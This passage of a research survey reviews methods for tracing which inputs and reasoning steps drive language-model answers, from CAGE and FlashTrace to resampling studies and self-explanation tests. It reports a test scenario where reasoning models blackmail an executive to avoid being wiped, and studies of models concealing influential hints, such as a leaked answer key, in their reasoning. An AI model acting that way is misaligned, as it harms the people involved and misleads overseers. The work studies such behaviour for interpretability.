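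The coverage results are weaker evidence than they look. In Walker and Ewetz's math example, genuine and unrelated sentences alternate, so four genuine sentences would come with about three unrelated ones. A method that scored all seven equally would give each genuine sentence 14% of the total, above the required 12.5%. It would therefore get perfect coverage without distinguishing genuine sentences from unrelated ones. Tracing may raise coverage partly by spreading credit more evenly.

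In another of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model had to list three of the five facts it was given, and it listed the second, third and fifth. When the target was the last two sentences of the list, CAGE also gave credit to the second fact, which the model had used in its first sentence. Walker and Ewetz see this as a sign that the model keeps track of the facts it has already used. But the second fact would also get credit if the later sentences had merely copied the format of the first.

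### What the path calculation assumes

CAGE can't represent evidence against an output. In the earlier example of an itinerary without commas, CAGE would set any negative score for the word "commas" to zero, so the instruction would disappear from the explanation.

The calculation also assumes that influence adds up linearly and passes along each path in fixed proportions. Suppose a reasoning step states that Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards, taking the name from the question and the distance from the report. If the answer is just "21 yards", it depends on the distance, but CAGE still passes some credit to the question for the name. Using smaller units than sentences would reduce this error.

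Dividing each row by its total also discards the overall size of the raw scores. If the policy and the message had raw scores of 4 and 1 for the reasoning step, they would become 0.8 and 0.2, but so would scores of 0.04 and 0.01. CAGE would therefore pass all of a step's credit back to earlier text even if the model wrote that step almost entirely from knowledge stored in its weights.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified way to trace influence, not as an account of the model's internal computation. They point out that integrated gradients and local surrogate models also rely on linear approximations. They argue that multiplying negative scores along a path would make the signs flip back and forth, cancel useful information and produce unstable totals.

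They tested these choices on 100 multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B. With sentence replacement as the base method, the area under the deletion curve was 0.241 for direct scores and 0.214 for tracing with the raw scores. Dropping the negative scores lowered it only to 0.212, and normalizing the rows as well lowered it to 0.186. The same pattern appeared on a 14-billion-parameter model. With attention × integrated gradients, all the traced versions were within 0.01 of one another on the 8B model. Normalizing helped one of the two base methods, but there is little evidence that dropping the negative scores was necessary. They didn't test normalized scores that kept their signs, and they suggest signed graphs as future work.

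### FlashTrace: a whole span in one pass

Most attribution methods explain one token at a time, so tracing through a 5,000-token response requires running the method 5,000 times. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for a response of that length. Their method, FlashTrace, treats the whole span as a single target.

Like ALTI-Logit, FlashTrace uses the fact that each layer's output at a position is a sum of contributions, many of them from earlier positions. If $y$ is the sum and $z$ is one contribution, the score of $z$ is how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

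$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For $y$ = (3, −1) and $z$ = (2, 1), the score is 4 − 3 = 1.

In an attention head, the contribution of source token $j$ to target position $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$. This vector is the same for every target position, so the total contribution to a span $S$ is

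$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

FlashTrace adds up the attention weights first, then processes the long vector once per source instead of once per pair of source and target. For a target of $M$ tokens, a context of $N$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers, this cuts the operations in each layer from about $MND$ to $N(M + D)$. With $M$ = 5,000 and $D$ = 4,096, that is about 2,250 times fewer.

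The measured saving was smaller but still large. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with information flow routes (IFR), a 2024 method that uses similar scores but explains one token at a time. With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and IFR took more than 38 minutes, making FlashTrace over 130 times faster. Its advantage over IFR is much smaller when the target is short. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, where the other methods explained only the final answer, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6.

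Treating a span as one target also loses detail, because contributions to different target tokens can point in opposite directions and cancel. Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace works best when the evidence is in a few clear places. When many tokens each contribute a little, important ones can drop out of the top ranks, and formatting tokens sometimes get too much credit.

### What recursion adds

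To trace credit through the reasoning, FlashTrace makes a second pass, or hop. The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it received in the first. In the refund example, the first pass gives 0.1 to the policy, 0.3 to the message and 0.6 to the reasoning step. The second pass gives 0.8 and 0.2, which FlashTrace multiplies by 0.6 and adds to the first scores, so the totals are again 0.58 and 0.42. With more hops, the input scores are

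$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

where $w^{(k)}$ contains the input tokens' scores after $k$ hops and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that is still on the reasoning at that point. The main tests used one hop.

FlashTrace did especially well at following chains of variable assignments. For a chain of ten, it ranked 51% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of the input, compared with 17% for the next best method. On several simpler retrieval tasks, it performed about as well as IFR.

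This lead doesn't show that the recursion itself helps. Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops only on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions:

| Hops | Area under deletion curve (RISE) | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Lower is better for both deletion-test scores. Pan and colleagues write that one hop significantly improves faithfulness. The hop moved credit from the reasoning to the input, but it made one score slightly better and the other slightly worse. IFR scored 0.146 and 0.228, so FlashTrace was ahead even without recursion.

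More detailed tracing may help more. Tracing every reasoning token separately improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.193, but took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 seconds for FlashTrace.

### Evidence used early in the trace

Stopping after one hop can bring back the original mistake. Suppose the chatbot in the refund example writes a second reasoning step, which depends 0.9 on the first step and 0.1 on the customer's message. The answer now gets its 0.6 from this second step. After one hop, the message leads the policy by 0.36 to 0.10, and the other 0.54 remains on the first step. A second hop passes that 0.54 back to the prompt, which puts the policy ahead by 0.53 to 0.47.

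In September 2026, Yuan, Wang and colleagues raised this objection to FlashTrace in *Tracing the Evidence*. They studied vision-language models, which divide an image into small patches and process them along with the text. Such a model often uses the image early in its reasoning and then works from its own description. In one example, an officer's cap affected the answer through words in the trace such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence, 51st when the researchers followed only the strongest path, and second when they added up all the paths.

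Their method, VTRACE, computes that sum as

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where $W$ contains the direct influences between tokens and $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of long paths. With $\gamma = 1$, which the researchers used, this is the same formula as CAGE's. But VTRACE divides all the influences by the largest one, instead of making each token's incoming influences add up to 1. The total credit can therefore grow with the number of paths, which doubles with each token added between source and target if every pair is connected. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same sum to IFR's scores, the best value of $\gamma$ was about 0.5, so long paths needed less weight there.

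VTRACE also adjusts the balance between image and text, because direct scores tend to favor text. It masks the image alone, the text alone, and then both together, and uses Shapley values to divide the effect between image and text.

The researchers compared VTRACE with seven methods, including FlashTrace, on six sets of visual reasoning questions. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE's area under the deletion curve averaged 18.0% lower than that of the best competing method. In an insertion test, which restores the highest-scoring tokens to a masked input, VTRACE did 7.1% better. Most of this advantage depended on the indirect paths. Removing them raised the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273, while removing the balance between image and text raised it only to 0.200. Scoring took little time once the model's internal values were available, and the whole attribution ran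 in about a quarter of a second per response.

Including longer paths also moved credit back to the image. The image received 0.7% of the answer's credit from direct influence, 1.6% from paths of up to two links, 6.2% from paths of up to eight, and 8.5% from all paths. Longer paths tend to reach further back, so some increase is expected. The removal tests are better evidence that the extra credit went to the right patches.

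It is unclear why indirect paths helped VTRACE so much and FlashTrace so little. The two studies used different models, data and scoring formulas. The number of hops can't be the whole explanation, because FlashTrace did no better with three hops than with one.

Both studies also measured the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. Such a test would give full weight to a prompt sentence that led only to a digression, although that sentence should get little credit in a correct explanation of the answer. The tests keep the original reasoning fixed, so they do not show whether the answer itself would change if the reasoning steps were resampled.

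### Conversations and agents

AI agents produce still more intermediate text, because they call tools, restate the results and act on them many turns later. *Tokengeist*, from July 2026, gives the example of an airline's agent that told a customer their travel insurance would provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the cancellation tool's result from the previous turn, which contained nothing about insurance. The claim came from an earlier turn, in which the agent had decided the customer was eligible. It had based that decision on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which it had found using an ID the customer gave near the start. The researchers call this failure to reach the original sources "provenance collapse".

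Their method traces a claim back one turn at a time:

1. Score every earlier turn by its most influential sentence, and follow the top three turns.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If a turn is a tool's result, go to the agent's call that produced it.
4. If the agent wrote the turn, make the whole turn the new target and return to step 1.

The search goes back at most eight links. The method then discards any link that scores below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. The resulting graph of turns is easier to inspect than a list of scores, but it could miss evidence that reached the answer along many weak paths.

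To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations, with some sources up to 17 links away. They used four open models of up to 8 billion parameters to compute the scores. Average attention found 11% to 38% of the original sources without recursion and 82% to 94% with it, depending on the model and the set of conversations.

A method can find more sources just by returning more turns, so precision matters too. The F1 score for identifying the relevant turns, which also penalizes wrong ones, rose from 43% to 80% on ConFETTI (shorter conversations) and from 22% to 69% on TauBench (longer conversations).

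Two comparisons help explain the gain. The first adds only the fixed link from a tool's result to its call. The second replaces attention with text similarity, which uses no information from inside the model. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Sources found, ConFETTI | Sources found, TauBench | F1 for links, ConFETTI | F1 for links, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, direct | 33.7% | 15.4% | 38.4% | 18.8% |
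| Attention, with tool links | 52.0% | 16.2% | 56.7% | 30.4% |
| Attention, recursive | 91.9% | 86.9% | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| Text similarity, direct | 58.5% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Text similarity, recursive | 80.7% | 76.5% | 37.4% | 14.7% |

The tool links alone account for much of the gain on the shorter conversations but almost none of the extra sources found on the longer ones. Recursion also raised ContextCite's F1 for links from 38% to 66% on ConFETTI and from 17% to 49% on TauBench.

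Direct attribution misses more sources when they are more turns back, and also when more links separate them from the target. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the target, direct attention found 65% of those one link away but only 30% of those two or three links away. For sources one link away, the share fell to 32% when they were ten or more turns back. With recursion, the share stayed between 88% and 96% in all these cases.

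Tracing takes three to four times as long as direct attribution with the same method. With average attention, tracing took about 0.6 seconds per target on the shorter conversations and 1.2 on the longer ones. Recursive ContextCite took 23 and 70 seconds respectively, because it needs new ablations for every turn it explains.

The gap between direct and recursive attribution was smaller when models traced conversations they had generated themselves. For the two models in the main comparison, direct attention found 64% to 70% of the sources on ConFETTI, while recursion found 94% to 98%. On TauBench, direct attention found 27% to 31% and recursion found 89% to 91%. These tests covered fewer targets because the researchers could use only those whose original chain of sources survived when the model rewrote the agent's turns.

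GPT models produced the correct answers in this benchmark by marking where in each conversation the information came from. The researchers reviewed a sample and settled the few cases in which no two annotations agreed. Recursive text similarity found more than three-quarters of the marked sources without measuring any influence on the model. A high score therefore shows that a method can find where a claim's information appeared earlier in the conversation, which is often what someone checking an agent needs. It doesn't show that the agent relied on those turns, since the fact might have come from its training or from another turn that repeated it.

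## Which reasoning steps change the answer

A reasoning step can lead to the answer even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. In the refund example, suppose someone deletes the step that concludes the order qualifies. If they let the model continue from that point, it may write the same conclusion again. If they keep the later steps instead, those steps may already contain the conclusion. Either way, the chatbot still offers the refund, and the deleted step looks unimportant.

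Another test is to interrupt the model after each step and make it answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. A model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four binary digits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 of the trace, the model suggested converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 19. Interrupting the model there doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has only planned the calculation and not yet done it.

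### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning. They generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compare the final answers. In the first group, the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which says little about what would happen without it. The method therefore keeps only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning, judged by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ the final answers with and without $S_i$, the score is

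$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \text{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". Suppose the model's answers split 90/10 between two options with the sentence and 50/50 without it. The score is then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A split of 10/90 with the sentence would also give 0.51, so the score shows how much the sentence changed the answers but not whether it improved them.

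Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt (including those that abandoned an earlier approach) had the highest importance, while recalled facts and calculations had less. When the model was instead forced to give an answer, calculations shifted that answer most. A calculation can produce the answer and still have low importance under resampling, because once the model has chosen a plan it may carry out the same calculation almost every time. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

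The method takes a great deal of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Even if the continuations that follow one sentence double as the "without" group for the next, an average trace needs about 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the original trace, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to explain one answer. The estimates also become unreliable when few of the replacement sentences, for instance fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original sentence.

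Attention offers a much faster but rougher measure. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it gets through these heads from sentences at least four places later. Plans, expressions of doubt and checks scored highest. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found much the same in another model. But the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace.

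Some evidence suggests that the receiver heads contribute to the model's accuracy. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut its accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they mostly chose other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

### Sampling noise and token limits

Even with 100 continuations, the measured rates are noisy. If the true chance of a correct answer stays at 50% throughout a trace, the measured rates before and after a sentence will differ by 14 percentage points or more about 5% of the time. In a trace of 144 sentences, about seven would look important by chance.

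In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by looking at the whole sequence of measurements and modeling the chance of reaching the original answer as flat stretches separated by jumps. They count a step as consequential only if the probability that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points is at least 95%. Such steps were fairly rare in traces from small Qwen3 models. In one trace, the model twice flagged a possible error in its work. The first time, the chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it rose from about 52% to 94% because the model found a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point.

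Their results support Bogdan and colleagues on expressions of doubt but not on calculations. In correct responses from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, expressions of doubt and calculations were both among the steps most likely to be consequential. The difference may come from the models or from how the two studies divide the text and define importance, so it seems too early to say that plans generally matter more than calculations. A step's importance is also hard to judge by reading it. Language models were far less accurate at picking out the consequential steps than sampling noise would allow.

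A limit on the length of continuations can create false turning points. If each continuation may use only 1,024 tokens, the success rate may jump only because the rest of the solution now fits. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested this with two small models on 89 mathematics problems by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem met the criterion for a real turning point, but 84 counted as unsolved and 43 were solvable from the first 16 tokens of the trace or fewer. In 37 of the other 51, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens usually succeeded too. The earlier reasoning still saved computation, since continuing it beat starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly.

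### Ideas that come back

The filter in *Thought Anchors* checks only the sentence that replaces the original. The model may express the same idea three sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep removing it. After each resampling, they look for the closest match to the removed sentence in the new text. If it is close enough, they resample from there. The number of rounds before the idea stops coming back is the sentence's resilience. They then measure importance using only continuations in which it never returns:

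$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = \text{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

The main case is a test scenario in which an AI model working for a company reads emails showing that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some traces contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These statements were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Under the original measure, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

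The result for planning sentences is less convincing than the result for survival statements. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model decide against it, so keeping only those continuations could make the plan look more influential than it was. This problem doesn't explain the low scores for survival statements as easily. However, those scores show only that the sentences had little effect, and Macar and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as an influence inside the model.

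Many earlier studies tested reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues compared these with resampled sentences, which the model itself had produced at the same point and which were chosen because they expressed doubt, an ethical concern or something similar. The handwritten sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones. On mathematics problems, it did so after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones, so handwritten edits don't always understate the effect of a step.

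Resampling can also show how an influence builds up. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong option. The researchers picked traces that reached this option without mentioning the hint, then gave the model the first part of each trace and the question without the hint. The longer the part they transplanted, the more often the model chose the hinted option. The rate usually rose gradually, which suggests that the hint had slightly biased many steps. (Whether a trace should have mentioned the hint is a separate question about honesty.)

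In a third case, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. On one résumé, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by 7.5 points. On another, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. A separate statistical analysis compared names typical of Black women with names typical of white men. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, but this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

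### AttriCoT: scoring one fixed trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go back to deleting steps from a finished trace, but they measure the effect on every later step as well as on the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, treats each sentence of the question and each step of the response as a unit. It removes one unit at a time and runs the model once on what remains, which gives the log-probability of all the later units. It then fits a linear causal model for each unit $t$ of the response:

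$$\ell_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s<t} w_{st}\,v_s$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the unit's average log-probability per token, $v_s$ is 1 if the earlier unit $s$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_{st}$ is the attribution score, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The number of forward passes is proportional to the number of units. A trace of 144 steps with a five-sentence question takes about 150 passes, none of which generates text.

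In this default version, the causal model adds little to leave-one-out, because if the fit has no penalty on large weights, $w_{st}$ is exactly the fall in $\ell_t$ when unit $s$ is removed. The model could add more in a second version that also removes random pairs of units, but this doubled the number of passes and improved the results only slightly.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the fall in each later unit's log-probability. They mainly compared AttriCoT with a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which also removes one sentence at a time but measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without that sentence. AttriCoT did better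 in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it beat the stronger version of the masking method by 3% to 19%. Asking a language model to rank the units did much worse. The circularity objection applies here too, since AttriCoT's scores measure almost the same thing as the test.

The scores also show that reliance on the question is high at the start of a response, falls as the model builds on its own steps, and rises again in the middle or later part of the trace. The researchers suggest that the model is then checking its answer against the question.

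### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use forced answers to find the point after which further reasoning no longer affects the result. They cut the trace after each sentence, make the model answer, and record its confidence $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

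For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model seemed to settle on its answer abruptly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after 13% to 23% for Gemma 4 26B. The text after the boundary often still contained words such as "wait" and "check". *APR* (2026) describes a similar stretch of repeated checking after the final answer first appears, even when that answer is wrong.

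To test whether the later reasoning mattered, Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems and changed some of the numbers by up to 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is tilted toward finding that later reasoning has no effect, because the model saw only altered text up to the boundary in the first condition but also had the intact earlier reasoning in the second. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The model may not need the later text to reach the answer, but it still reads that text, and errors there can change the answer.

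The boundary also depends on forcing an answer. A model might give 20 if interrupted and 19 if allowed to continue, and its final answer is known only once the trace ends. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it had settled on its final answer. Stopping gpt-oss-20b the first time the probe predicted this saved 39% of the reasoning tokens on mathematics problems and kept 89% of the model's accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The largest median saving in any setting was 55%. The researchers note that the later reasoning may have uses that a forced answer doesn't capture, such as helping with follow-up questions.

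### Choosing which segments to train on

If much of a trace contributes little, training a model to imitate all of it may teach it to ramble. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use integrated gradients to choose what the model should learn. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then attribute the correct answer to every token. For a segment of $N$ tokens with scores $a_1, \ldots, a_N$, they compute

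$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

Token scores of 3, −1, 2 and −2 give a segment a strength of 4 and a consistency of 0.25. Four scores of 2 give the same strength but a consistency of 1. The method ranks segments by strength, takes the smallest set that accounts for 70% of the total strength, and drops any segments in that set with a consistency above 0.8. The reasoning is that uniformly positive scores often come from restating the obvious, while mixed scores suggest that the model is weighing possibilities.

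This leaves about a third of the segments and 45% of the tokens. During training, the model still reads the whole trace but learns to predict only the chosen segments. Compared with training on all segments, this improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the output by up to 18%.

Wang and colleagues chose integrated gradients because, unlike leave-one-out, it can credit a step whose result appears again later. But the method works on a fixed trace, so it can't measure whether a step led the model to write later steps.

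### One trace or many

Wei and colleagues defend scoring a single trace because that is the text a user sees and wants explained, and because forward passes take far less compute than generating new traces. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough to understand what caused a decision, since the model could have reasoned in many other ways from the same prompt.

The two approaches would probably rank the steps of the binary-digits example differently. If the rest of the trace is fixed, removing the suggestion to convert to decimal should hardly affect the answer of 19, because the whole calculation is still there. The line that computes 18 + 1 = 19 should get much more credit. Resampling should reverse this order, because the model almost always writes that line once it has found that the logarithm lies between 18 and 19, but it doesn't always suggest converting to decimal.

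Analyzing a fixed trace is the right way to find out where a wrong number in the answer came from, or whether one step drew on another, and it is the only practical method for thousands of traces. Resampling is needed to tell whether a decision would have changed if the model had not generated a certain thought, or to make a general claim, such as that self-preservation drives blackmail. Anyone trying to prevent a behavior by blocking a step should also check how often the idea reappears afterward.

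If the model gives the same answer in all 100 continuations from every point, resampling gives every step a score of zero. Bogdan and colleagues therefore chose problems that the model sometimes got wrong. A fixed-trace method can still rank the steps when the answer never varies.

Resampling may not be necessary at every sentence. Macar and colleagues suggest choosing the positions strategically. In a 144-sentence trace, one could resample at every twelfth sentence, then at each sentence within the interval where the answers changed most. That would take about 23 positions instead of 144, but it could miss two nearby steps whose effects cancel out.

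## Asking the model what influenced it

Resampling a single reasoning trace can take millions of tokens. Asking the model what influenced its answer takes one extra response, and it works through any chat window because it requires neither weights nor probabilities. The model's self-explanation can take three forms:

- **Importance scores.** The model rates each word or passage, or lists the few that mattered most.
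- **Counterfactual edits.** The model rewrites the input so that it would give a different answer. If it rejected a job applicant, it might change "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS".
- **Free-text reasons.** The model explains its answer in prose, either afterward or in the reasoning that comes before it.

Scores and edits point to particular words, so a researcher can test them by changing those words and rerunning the model. A free-text reason may instead state a general principle, which is harder to test.

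### Early comparisons with removal

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score every word from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with scores from leave-one-out and LIME, which fits a linear model to the results of random removals, much as ContextCite does. ChatGPT's interface gave no probabilities, so they used the confidence the model wrote next to its label. The table shows the results when ChatGPT gave the label first and the scores second.

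| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changes when the top word is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's on the first two measures. LIME needed an average of 183 extra queries per sentence, which took about 20 minutes. Leave-one-out had the same built-in advantage in the last column as on the top-1 drop.

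However, the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that either the tests were too weak to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods were mediocre. Some evidence suggests that the tests were weak. Deleting one word rarely changed ChatGPT's stated confidence, and for every method the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it was within 0.03 of zero.

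ChatGPT's scores also look more like rough guesses than measurements. The average sentence had 18 words but only three to six different scores, mostly round numbers such as 0.5. One review praised a film's "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT gave "conflicted" a score of −0.5 when it scored the words before choosing a label, and 0.8 when it scored them afterward.

Asking for an explanation can change the answer too. ChatGPT's accuracy was 92% without explanations, 88% when it explained after answering and 85% when it explained first. The prompt asked for the explanation before the model answered, so the request could affect the answer even when the answer came first. Asking in a separate message after the model has answered would avoid this.

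Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test that doesn't use confidence numbers. They asked a model to list the words it needed for its answer, replaced those words with "[REDACTED]", and asked the original question again in a new chat, this time allowing the answer "unknown". The list passed if the model answered "unknown", because it had then correctly identified words it needed. In a second version, the model wrote a counterfactual, editing the text so that its answer would change to the opposite. The edit passed if the model gave that opposite answer when shown the edited text. In a third version, the model redacted the important words itself.

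They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on four tasks. When the models judged the sentiment of reviews, edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon. Results also varied by task, as Llama 2 70B produced reliable edits only for sentiment, and reliable word lists only for a simple reading test and a test of whether one text implies another. Rewording the prompts made little difference for this model. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

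Even a pass is limited evidence that a model knows what influenced it. A model could pass by redacting the whole review, although the researchers didn't see this happen. They also point out that a model could pass by imitating people well, both when it answers and when it explains. Most readers of a film review would choose "excellent" as the decisive word, even if they knew nothing about the model.

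In the later tests by Basu and colleagues on passages and by Wei and colleagues on reasoning steps, measuring did better than asking.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* tests a model's explanations by comparing attribution scores, without removing the words the explanations mention. The researchers computed scores for the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and for the text of its explanation, then measured the rank correlation between the two sets. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B chose "windy" for a question about sailing, and the words "sails" and "windy" had high attribution scores for this answer. The scores for an explanation that the wind fills the sails had a correlation of 0.25 with the answer's scores, compared with 0.08 for an explanation that focused on calm seas.

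The study covers more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models, usually with five explanations for each. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions, the explanations' correlation with LIME averaged 0.18, ranging from 0.05 for the worst of the five to 0.32 for the best. Their correlation with a version of integrated gradients averaged 0.42. The correlations were about the same for right and wrong answers.

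The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the models to prefer the best of the five explanations to the worst. On the common-sense questions, this raised the average LIME correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the contrast with a worse explanation seems to matter.

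These gains mostly disappeared when the researchers trained with one attribution method and tested with another. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three choices overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of five explanations would give the same two figures, though the researchers call this moderate agreement. A second similarity measure, which they hadn't trained on, rose by as much as 93%, from about 0.01 to 0.02. They argue from this that the training didn't just exploit quirks of one method, but both measures use the same attribution scores. So there is little evidence that the explanations became more faithful in a sense that doesn't depend on the attribution method.

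The comparison also leaves out the content of the explanation. Suppose a hint determined a model's answer, and the model then wrote "The hint did not affect my answer." The hint would strongly influence both texts, so the correlation could be high even though the explanation is false.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In a hint test, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mentioned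 such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models did.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged influential hints under two grading methods. It leaves out one hint, which only reordered the options.

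| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

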